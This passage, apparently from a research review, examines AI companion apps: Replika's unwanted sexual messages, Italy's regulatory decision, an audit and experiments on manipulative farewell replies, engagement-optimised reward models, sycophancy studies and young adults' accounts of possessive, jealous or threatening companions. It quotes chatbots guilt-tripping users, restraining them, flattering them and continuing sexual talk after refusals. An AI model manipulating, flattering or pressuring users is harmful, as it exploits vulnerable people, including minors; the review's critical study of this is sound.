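The third explanation is financial, since Luka charged for romantic and sexual features and a flirtatious free version could advertise the paid one. Reviewers described receiving a blurred image, recognisably a nude or someone in underwear, followed by an offer to subscribe. One reviewer said this happened at the seventh message. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars could first send selfies, and peaked that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Replika's advertisements still promoted flirting and provocative pictures in the summer of 2024.

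The blurred images are the strongest evidence of a commercial motive, because someone had to design a picture that unlocks with a subscription. That motive explains much less about why a "brother" flirted with a paying customer. Training data or ratings are more plausible causes in that case, though only Luka has the records that could show how much each contributed.

### Luka's reply and the Italian decision

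Replika did not respond when Live Science asked about the study. Its website said that users could "teach" the chatbot to behave and that the company filtered harmful material out of its training data.

In 2023, Luka told the Garante that it had trained its models to avoid inappropriate replies, and that it used human reviewers and filters that recognised phrases linked to harmful behaviour. It said users could report offensive messages, and that it used these reports to improve the model. It also said that a paywall kept all adult content out of children's reach. The reviews about blurred images are hard to reconcile with this last claim, because the users who received the images had not yet paid.

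On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to minors, and Luka blocked the app there. In June the authority suspended the order on several conditions, including an age check and a way to report inappropriate content.

In its final decision, in April 2025, the Garante found that Luka had broken European data protection law in three ways at the time of the original order. The company had not identified the legal grounds for each use of personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no system for checking users' ages. Luka maintained that the app already had an age gate, but the Garante found that registration required only a name, an email address and a gender, and that Replika did not block users who made clear they were minors.

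The newer age checks were also weak. Children could register with a false date of birth, then enter the real one and keep their access. Users who failed the check were supposed to wait 24 hours, but they could avoid the wait by using a private browsing window and another email address. Investigators could flag a message as inappropriate but could not find out what happened to the report. Reviewers' downvotes similarly appeared to do nothing.

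The Garante's *AI*, a press release from May 2025, announced a €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model, and noted a pending appeal. The decision supports what reviewers wrote about children getting into the app, but it does not rule on whether Replika harassed anyone. In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly over its safeguards for minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

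### Removing erotic roleplay

Luka responded to the Italian order in February 2023 by removing erotic roleplay in Italy and well beyond. Harassment complaints in the app store fell markedly. Many adults who had enjoyed the feature were distraught when their companions began turning them down. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes how Luka restored some erotic roleplay for paying users after the outcry. By the end of March, the company was telling the Garante that people who had been active on 1 February could have sexual conversations but new users could not.

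Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues used the removal as a natural experiment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they compared posts on a Replika forum from the 30 days before and after the change. They did the same on a ChatGPT forum for the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor. Across the 54,861 posts they analysed, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

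About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also used terms such as "depressed" or "suicide". Posts related to mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts on the forum, or about one in 150, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which cites an earlier paper by the Harvard group. These figures are based on word counts rather than diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably more attached to their AI companions than most users are.

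*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) suggests why an update could hurt users so much. It found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises related work by the same group, in which users expected to mourn their Replika more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a beloved pet.

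Luka could hardly have left the feature as it was, given the complaints from minors, but warning users about the change might have reduced their distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which users felt less loss if they knew an immersive AI interaction was about to end, and the warning helped strongly attached users most. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, and reactions to it were milder than to Replika's sudden change. But the two apps attract different users and the updates removed different things, so the comparison cannot show how much the notice helped.

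Boles writes that Replika remains banned in Italy, which does not fit with the Garante's suspension of its order in June 2023.

### Boundaries in teenagers' posts

The Replika reviews end in 2023, but a later study describes similar behaviour on other apps. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms related to attachment and overuse. A language model then picked out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of exams, but nobody verified their ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model selected were correct, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts.

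The final collection contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts about Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and other chatbots. Software grouped the quotations by topic, and two of the researchers then interpreted the groups together, without separately checking whether they agreed.

One of the seven themes, found in 801 posts, is chatbots behaving in romantic, sexual or stereotyped ways against the user's wishes. One user set up a character as a parent, but it kept making the relationship sexual. When another chatbot was told to stop, it replied that it would continue. Another user disclosed being under age during a roleplay, and the chatbot continued with sexual language and unwanted touching of the user's character. Some users resorted to editing the chatbot's messages.

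The 801 posts are about 20% of the collection, but the theme also includes complaints such as a chatbot getting a character's gender wrong. The researchers had also selected posts for signs of attachment and overuse. The figure therefore does not measure the share of teenagers who receive unwanted sexual messages. The accounts do show that, in at least some conversations, neither a refusal nor a stated age reliably stopped the behaviour.

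Some of the same posters opposed shutting teenagers out. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction ended their access, and others wanted limits on sexual content only. In the review study, Namvarpour and colleagues had proposed measures closer to such limits than to a ban: boundaries that users set at the start, regular checks that they are still comfortable, and a safeword that always works. The safeword would be more reliable than "stop" only if it triggered a control outside the language model, because the model can fail to respond to either word.

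## Messages that pressure users not to leave: an audit and three experiments

Forum posts and app reviews cannot show how often a chatbot misbehaves, because the people who write them usually have something to report. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) instead studied goodbyes, which come up in many conversations. They sent 200 farewells to each of six apps and counted the replies that pressed the user to stay. They then tested whether some of those replies worked on volunteers. The abstract mentions four experiments, but the text describes only three with participants, 3,458 people in all.

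### How often people say goodbye

A chatbot can respond to a goodbye only if the user says one, and many people close the app without doing so. The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and common misspellings. These appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app with an AI companion. They also appeared in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

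The paper's closing discussion says that nearly a quarter of users say goodbye, which is true only of Cleverbot. Across all three sets, users say goodbye in 12.8% of conversations.

Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. But length alone may explain some of the increase, because the program searched whole conversations and longer ones contain more text that could match.

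### How the audit worked

GPT-4o played the user. It opened with a question or a casual remark and kept the chat going for four exchanges, under instructions to sound natural and ask follow-up questions. The researchers then sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the chatbot's reply.

They started every conversation afresh so that the app's memory of an earlier one could not affect the result. On Replika, they created a new profile each time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random.

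The apps and their replies were real, but a language model played the user saying goodbye. The abstract nonetheless describes the 1,200 messages as "real farewells", a phrase that Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* repeated.

Two of the authors read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and coded each reply. They applied the categories consistently. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.91 for Chai and at least 0.97 for the other apps. But they had predicted that Flourish would show no manipulation, and the paper describes no step to hide from them which app a reply came from.

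| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | Advertising at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. Two of the five apps raise the average considerably, since the other three, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, average 23.7%. The average also gives each app equal weight however many people use it, so it is not the chance that an app will respond manipulatively to a typical user's goodbye.

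An early version of the abstract gave the figure as 43%, which Futurism's article still uses. The latest version gives 37% in the abstract and 37.4% in the results, but "nearly half" in the closing discussion.

These percentages are shares of farewells, not of conversations. If people said goodbye to the five apps as often as they did in the three sets of conversations, manipulative replies to farewells would appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations. This estimate is rough because none of the three sets came from those apps.

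### Six tactics

The examples below come from the paper and from Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. They add up to 401, more than the 374 manipulative replies, because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Replies | Share of replies from the five apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 | 12.8% |
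| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 | 7.9% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 58 | 5.8% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 50 | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the farewell | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 12 | 1.2% |

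"Emotional neglect" is a confusing name, because it is the chatbot that claims to suffer from the user's neglect.

The most common tactic is also the mildest. Many people would say "You're leaving already?" at a party after only four exchanges, and De Freitas and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison. "Are you going somewhere?" could be ordinary small talk. The more serious replies, in which the chatbot claims to be hurt or acts out holding the user back, made up 10.2% to 12.9% of the total, depending on how many did both, which is still a lot after such a short conversation.

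A broader definition would raise the rate instead. The scoring instructions for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, list cliffhangers and guilt, but also friendlier phrases such as "I'm always here for you" and "Come back anytime". Under those rules, some of the replies that the audit classed as harmless would probably count as attempts to retain the user.

### What the messages did to people

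To test whether the tactics worked, the researchers recruited 1,161 American adults through an online research platform. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then announced that the required time was over and asked the participant to choose one of three farewells. Jessie's reply depended on which of six groups the participant was in. The control group read "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day". The other five groups each got one of the tactics, but the team did not test ignoring the farewell.

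Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table shows what the average participant did after Jessie's reply.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
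| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

Every tactic outperformed the control message on all three measures. The strongest was the fear-of-missing-out message, which appealed to users' curiosity: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

The abstract's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the messages column. The hook drew 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 for the control, which is 15.7 times as many. The increase of 3.37 messages is 14.7 times the control figure, and the researchers evidently rounded 14.7 down to 14.

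The multiple is so large because the control group did almost nothing after saying goodbye. The hook kept people for an extra 82 seconds, about 9% of the chat they had just finished, and their messages averaged about five words. Someone who responded to it every evening would spend another eight hours a year in the app. But participants in this experiment said goodbye to Jessie only once, and people may stop asking about the "one more thing" after a few disappointments.

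The comparison has a flaw that matters more than the arithmetic, which is that the control message closes the conversation while the hook leaves it open. Participants presumably had to write something to hear the rest. A harmless reply with a question in it, such as "Bye! Any plans for tonight?", might also have kept people talking. No group received one, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from emotional pressure and how much from having something to answer. The restraint message contains no question and still drew 1.59 messages, so an unanswered question cannot be the whole explanation.

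The figures also include the effect of Jessie's later messages. One participant who stayed received further pleas, including "Don't I matter to you at all?"

Real users might respond more or less strongly than the participants, who said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Paid volunteers also have reason to finish a task and move on. The participants earned a small bonus for each extra minute, but the researchers didn't tell them about it beforehand.

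### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply appeared. The researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of a message's effect is explained by a particular feeling. A feeling can explain part of the effect only if the message changes it and it is associated with staying longer.

Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on how long participants stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. For every tactic, anger explained part of the increase in messages and words but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed participants sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

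People gave these ratings after they had already stayed or left, and someone who has just spent a minute and a half asking about a secret may infer that they were curious. The team's next experiment gives better evidence because it randomly assigned people to different messages and compared the groups. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, average curiosity was 68 out of 100 after the hook and 52 after a neutral goodbye. Average enjoyment was 57 after the hook and 58 after the neutral goodbye. The enjoyment questions asked whether continuing seemed likely to be fun, so the hook did not make people expect a better time if they stayed.

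The lack of guilt is less surprising given that Jessie was a stranger. A plea from a companion of two years might have a different effect. The pleading messages could still be manipulative, since an attempt to make someone feel guilty can fail.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and these messages still count as engagement in the experiment.

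Some participants were irritated, but more were polite. The restraint message produced the most hostility, with 32.6% reacting negatively and one asking, "Are you threatening me?" After the plea that Jessie existed solely for them, 54.2% answered courteously, and one participant who was trying to leave told the chatbot to take care of itself. Everyone who wrote back after the hook showed curiosity, usually by asking what the one more thing was.

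### Five minutes or fifteen

The second experiment tested whether a longer conversation makes people easier to keep in the chat. In it, 1,160 adults chosen to resemble the American population chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes and then received the hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook again kept people chatting longer, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to its effect.

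The hook evidently works even after 15 minutes of use, before users have formed much of a relationship with the app. But the experiment used the tactic that depends least on a relationship, and it is still unknown whether pleading works better on attached users. Over months of use, the pressure can also take other forms, such as the constant follow-up questions that users describe in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026).

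### What a company risks

One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". The discussion prompted a third experiment, on whether such messages could hurt the company behind them.

This time 1,137 adults, again chosen to resemble the population, read a two-line exchange with the companion of an invented company, Companiona, instead of chatting themselves. They then rated how they would respond as customers. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the restraint message and 70 after the plea not to leave. After the curiosity hook it averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell.

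Agreement that the company deserved to be sued followed the same pattern, at 17 for the neutral farewell, 37 for restraint, 31 for pleading and 17 for the hook. A separate question on legal liability is less informative, because participants rated the company's liability at 58 out of 100 even when the chatbot had written only "Okay. That's all for now."

According to the abstract, the tactics that extend use also raise the risks to the firm, but the experiment found no such increase for the most effective tactic, the curiosity hook. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas attributes this to people being "not very good at detecting" manipulation by curiosity. His own data complicate that explanation, because readers rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than the neutral farewell but did not hold it against the company.

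De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that apps should seriously consider whether to keep using these tactics, or at least consider "only using some of them". Awkwardly, a company that wanted longer chats without angry customers could take the findings as a reason to drop the pleading and keep the cliffhangers. Real customers might behave differently, though, since reading two lines about an imaginary app is very different from deciding whether to cancel a subscription.

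### Where the replies come from

The companies had a motive to keep users from leaving. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a farewell is a voluntary signal that the user is about to go, and that an app that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" it. But the audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, and the paper includes no account from the companies. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that design intent shapes how an app behaves, but they leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, optimisation of the model or side effects of training, and whether designers know how common the replies are.

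Flourish is the main evidence that the manipulation is intentional. It gave no manipulative replies in 200, so its true rate is probably below 2%, which clearly shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, and its result cannot show which of them matters. It offers a single wellness coach instead of a range of characters such as lovers and villains, and at the time it had no advertisements and nothing to buy.

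Flourish does encourage users to come back. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the app rewards activity with badges and streaks. Flourish now lists in-app purchases in Apple's app store, so repeating the audit would show whether it still lets users leave without pressure now that it has a commercial motive to keep them.

De Freitas advises Flourish and holds shares in it, according to a disclosure in the paper by Cachia and colleagues, a trial of the app that he co-wrote. The working paper on farewells does not mention this, although Flourish supplied one of its datasets and serves as its good example. The disclosure gives no start date, so the tie may have begun after the audit. It matters for the contrast between Flourish and its competitors, which rests on the authors' own coding, but has no obvious bearing on the experiments with Jessie.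 The authors say they have put their data online, so someone without a stake could code the replies again.

### Fiction and user-written characters

A model's replies may pressure users to stay because it was trained on stories in which characters do this. The restraint replies read like fiction, with actions written between asterisks, and characters in novels often beg someone who is leaving to stay. Chai's developers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) report in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that they trained a general language model further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies "bland and uninteresting".

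Users write many of the characters on some apps, and a possessive boyfriend who pressures users to stay may be what his creator and fans wanted. Because the researchers picked popular characters at random, the rates for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI partly reflect users' tastes. Sending the same farewells to a possessive character and a non-possessive one on the same app would show how much the character affects the replies.

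That explanation doesn't work for Replika, which gives each user one companion and still reached 31%. Some of its replies may instead reflect a general tendency to ask questions. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Replika consistently asked questions when users were vulnerable, so a question after a goodbye may not be a response to the goodbye.

### Optimising for longer chats

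A company's chatbot can also send manipulative farewells without anyone deciding to write them. Irvine and colleagues, most of them at the company that runs Chai, described a method that could have this effect. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. Chai's chatbot then drafted several replies at a time, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

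In tests on Chai's users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The paper doesn't discuss farewells, but a kind goodbye is usually the last message in a conversation, so such a system would count it as a failure nearly every time. Because a message like "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would usually count as a success, the reward model would learn from the data alone to score it higher than a kind goodbye. The developers might never see an example.

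Developers would still have chosen the goal of prolonging conversations. Irvine and colleagues state that they want to prioritise engagement to keep users, which documents that goal in Chai's case but not an intention to use guilt.

Chai nevertheless had the lowest rate of the five apps that produced manipulative replies. Its system may have changed between 2023 and the audit, and the researchers reached it through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company that optimises hardest for engagement manipulates most. Advertising doesn't predict the rates well either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads.

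### Evidence that could settle the question

Buttons are better evidence of a company's intent than chatbot replies, because a language model does not generate them during a chat. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app called Cute AI that begs users not to leave and offers two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The example comes from a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Cute AI was not in the audit, so its buttons are not evidence of what the six audited companies intended.

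Any proof of intent at those companies would be in their internal records. An app usually gives its model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before a conversation starts. If the prompt included an instruction for characters to resist goodbyes, that would show deliberate design. Test results that ranked farewell replies by how long users stayed would show that the company at least knew the replies' effect when it chose them. If the records contained neither, the replies would more likely have come from imitation of fiction or general optimisation. Even then, a company that read the audit and left the replies in place would be doing so knowingly.

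The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, has demanded records of this kind. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks companies how they link revenue to engagement and what they have done to increase the "frequency or duration" of chats. It also requests the system prompts of the 25 most popular characters in each age group, and asks whether the company or its users determine how a character communicates.

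Of the seven companies the FTC named as recipients, only Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, runs an app in the audit. The public may never see the company's answers in full, because the agency reports confidential information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this difficulty by regulating the message instead of the motive. Oregon and Washington both passed laws on companion chatbots in March 2026 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). In Oregon, a chatbot may not simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to end a conversation (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Washington's rules for minors go further. Companies must take reasonable measures against simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a chat, cut back or delete the account (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts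 Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*).

Those provisions describe the plea not to leave almost exactly, and they apply regardless of what produced it. They do not mention the curiosity hook, which kept people longest in the experiment. The Washington State Legislature's bill text also covers statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", which might include the hook, but a regulator would then have to show that the statement was designed for that purpose.

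## Interviews and diaries of young adults dating an AI

The farewell experiments left open how people respond to a companion they are already attached to. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 young adults who were dating an AI or had done so, and asked to see parts of their chats. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes how the same participants' relationships began and ended, and what the participants gained from them.

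### An interview, then a diary

The 16 participants, half of them women, came from seven countries. All began their relationships between the ages of 18 and 25, though one man had just turned 26 when he took part. Ten used companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Maoxiang, a Chinese app. The other six had relationships with general-purpose chatbots: three with ChatGPT, one with DeepSeek, one with Grok, and one with both Claude and Gemini.

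The video interviews lasted 66 minutes on average and covered each relationship from its beginning. Participants then had a week to complete an optional "diary" by looking back through their chats and pasting screenshots under 13 prompts, such as a bedtime conversation, a milestone or a moment of tension. They could also complete a sentence about how each one had made them feel. Twelve people submitted a diary, and a thirteenth shared a complete chat log instead.

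Studies that combine interviews and diaries usually start with the diary. Chen and Hiniker interviewed participants first to build trust before they decided whether to share their messages.

This diary was mostly written looking back over months, whereas most diaries record events as they happen, before people know how things will turn out. Its screenshots preserve what the chatbot wrote, but not how the user felt at the time. They are still a useful check on memory. People remember a threat or a marriage proposal, but few would remember that a chatbot kept ending its messages with a question. A screenshot can also show what the user typed just before a strange reply, which a retelling may leave out.

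The researchers sorted the chatbots' behaviour into three groups: manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating relational boundaries. They agreed on these groups through discussion, and report neither a kappa nor the number of participants who described each behaviour.

### Making the relationship feel real

Manufacturing intimacy covers behaviour that speeds up a relationship or makes it seem more real. The woman who used Claude and Gemini was discussing a topic with her chatbot when it wrote an essay about it and thanked "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes.

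A 20-year-old Maoxiang user felt lonely on a trip and sent her AI companion a photo of the place. It recommended a Hunanese restaurant nearby. When she found the restaurant and asked how the companion knew about it, the companion said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was invented but no longer felt alone.

The researchers conclude that companions are quick to start romances, but that was not everyone's experience. When an 18-year-old told DeepSeek that she loved it, it gently turned her down for three or four days and encouraged her to love someone in the real world. It agreed only after she said the refusals were hurting her, which looks more like sycophancy than pursuit. It also assured her that it "truly existed".

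Four of the 16 participants wondered whether their companion could join them outside the chat, in this life or the next, or firmly believed that it could. One ChatGPT user imagined waking in his companion's arms after he died. Another heard something while cycling home in tears and stopped to look around in case his companion had come to find him.

The study included no clinical assessment, so it is unclear whether any of these beliefs were delusions. The cyclist later recognised that he had developed a fixation. The share is also very uncertain. Even if the 16 participants had been a random sample, four cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

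### Taking the user's side

The researchers also count constant agreement as a way of manufacturing intimacy. The Maoxiang user said she turned to her companion more often because it reliably supported her. If you tell it about a problem with your boyfriend, she said, "he's going to tell you that you're right and your boyfriend's wrong". Her example was probably hypothetical, because Chen and Hiniker also quote her saying she had never been in a relationship before.

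A chatbot in this position receives only the user's side. If it agrees that her boyfriend is at fault, she may return to the argument more convinced that she is right.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with general-purpose models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

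In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic version, which took their side, rated themselves as more in the right than those given a non-sycophantic version, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to make amends, rated the chatbot's answers more highly, and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect.

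The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The other chatbot challenged people, which could also explain part of the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. The effect in its title resembles one that a Character.AI user described to Chen and Hiniker. She said that after so much validation from her companion, she found it harder to comfort other people.

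A company can use its own logs to count how often its chatbot takes sides, which interviews cannot show. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. It often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, having heard only the user's account. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they did not.

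Anthropic then trained newer models on similar scenarios. In a test that continued conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as its predecessor. These figures come from Anthropic's assessment of its own product, with another Claude model as the grader. They are also weak evidence about AI companions that play a devoted partner for months.

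### Companions that need looking after

The second group, co-dependency, includes chatbots that ask for reassurance. A 24-year-old ChatGPT user told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it was okay, but that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it. He had not mentioned leaving, but a reader who couldn't see the exact messages might assume he had. He shared excerpts for the diary, but the paper doesn't label which quotations come from screenshots and which from interviews.

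The Maoxiang user's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, and expressed disbelief when she said yes. She suspected that its unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. Even so, she felt that it might need her company more than she needed it.

Other behaviour in this group is harder to fault, such as remarks that a good friend might also make. A Replika user worried that she would die alone, and her companion told her that she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". When she later said she wanted to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her and added that it would always be there.

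Users described AI companions as needy well before today's models. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written on r/replika between 2017 and 2021. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a theory to test.

Their main category was emotional dependence, in which people stayed attached to Replika even when it made them feel worse. They argue that this differs from other dependence on technology because users believed Replika had needs and tried to meet them. One user felt guilty for neglecting it and imagined it sitting by its phone. Another told Replika about plans to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. Some Replikas also talked about killing themselves.

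Laestadius and colleagues found these posts by searching for terms such as "lonely" and "depressed", so the sample cannot show how common dependence was. The posts do show that a companion can be needy even when it runs on an older model and its character was not written by a stranger. Some users blamed themselves because they thought Replika was mirroring their own depression.

An interview can follow a relationship over time, whereas most forum posts describe a single moment. Of the 16 people in the 2026 study, 13 had experienced conflicts with their companion. Seven had broken up with it, and five of those went back. Many conflicts arose from memory failures, software updates or new safety rules rather than from the chatbot's manner. The Maoxiang user left because she doubted that the relationship was authentic, but she could not stay away for more than a few days and said it felt "like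 taking drugs".

### Threats, jealousy and arguments

The most serious accounts are in the third group, boundary violations. A 21-year-old woman dated a Character.AI character that another user had based on a possessive figure from a book she didn't know. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later told her she looked like an idiot and should not wear a dress to a party. When she wanted to break up, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her scared to try another AI relationship.

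Another Character.AI user had a human boyfriend, whom she began calling her "boy best friend" because the companion reacted jealously to the word "boyfriend". She said that when she travelled to his city, the companion sent notifications to her phone, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" She shared no screenshots, so the wording comes from memory.

Two women described sexual advances that continued after they objected, like those in the app-store reviews. When the woman with the possessive character told it to stop, it apologised and then started again. The Maoxiang companion responded to a similar complaint by claiming that sexuality was part of its nature.

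A 23-year-old's companion on the app BIMOBIMO blocked her when they argued, and she had to win it back. This took so many messages that she would use up her free daily allowance and have to pay for more.

All the accounts of boundary violations quoted in the paper come from these four women, who all used companion apps. Some accounts of escalation and neediness come from users of general-purpose chatbots. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but it could also reflect the ready-made characters that companion apps offer.

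### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

A deceptive pattern, also called a dark pattern, is an interface that manipulates people into giving up money, time or data. The researchers propose a new category, relationship-based deceptive patterns, which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Milder forms, such as a pop-up that expresses disappointment when someone declines an offer, are older than AI companions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) similarly describes chatbots that keep people engaged by acting as if they had an emotional stake in the relationship.

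The definition requires a behaviour to benefit the product at the user's expense. The arguments on BIMOBIMO fit well because they led to a payment, though there is no evidence that anyone at the company planned them. The suicide threat may have been an attempt to keep the user, but it fits badly because it frightened her away from AI relationships altogether, which benefits a company little. In the farewell experiments, pleading also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

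Notifications are a stronger candidate, because a company has to build a system to send them. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script on five companion apps, from signing up to cancelling a subscription. All five encouraged regular visits, for example by expressing worry when the user had been away or sending notifications. Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning on notifications.

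Rauh and colleagues use a definition of dark patterns that does not depend on the designer's intent, though researchers still have to judge whether the user is worse off.

Characters written by users explain some of the jealousy. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.8 million descriptions of Character.AI characters and analysed 2,468 of them. Of the 1,468 most popular, 18% set up an unhealthy attachment, using words such as "jealous" or "obsessive", compared with 9% of a random sample. Violence or abuse appeared in 22% of the popular descriptions and 12% of the random ones. The descriptions show what creators wanted rather than how the chatbots behaved, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots send threats or jealous messages.

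Character.AI bears some responsibility for the suicide threat even if the character's creator wanted such behaviour, because the company's model generated the threat and the company could have tried to block it. The user who received it had not asked for such a character and wanted the app to filter what its chatbots say.

Companies, as well as outside creators, write possessive characters. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, xAI described Ani, a companion on Grok, as "codependent" in its instructions for the character and told it to initiate explicit behaviour. Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Grok also used push notifications to continue sexual scenarios.

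The ChatGPT companion that expressed a fear of being forgotten is harder to explain. Its user may have asked for an insecure girlfriend, or the model may have gradually taken on that role over months of affectionate conversation. The paper does not include the instructions or earlier messages that could show which happened.

### What participants valued

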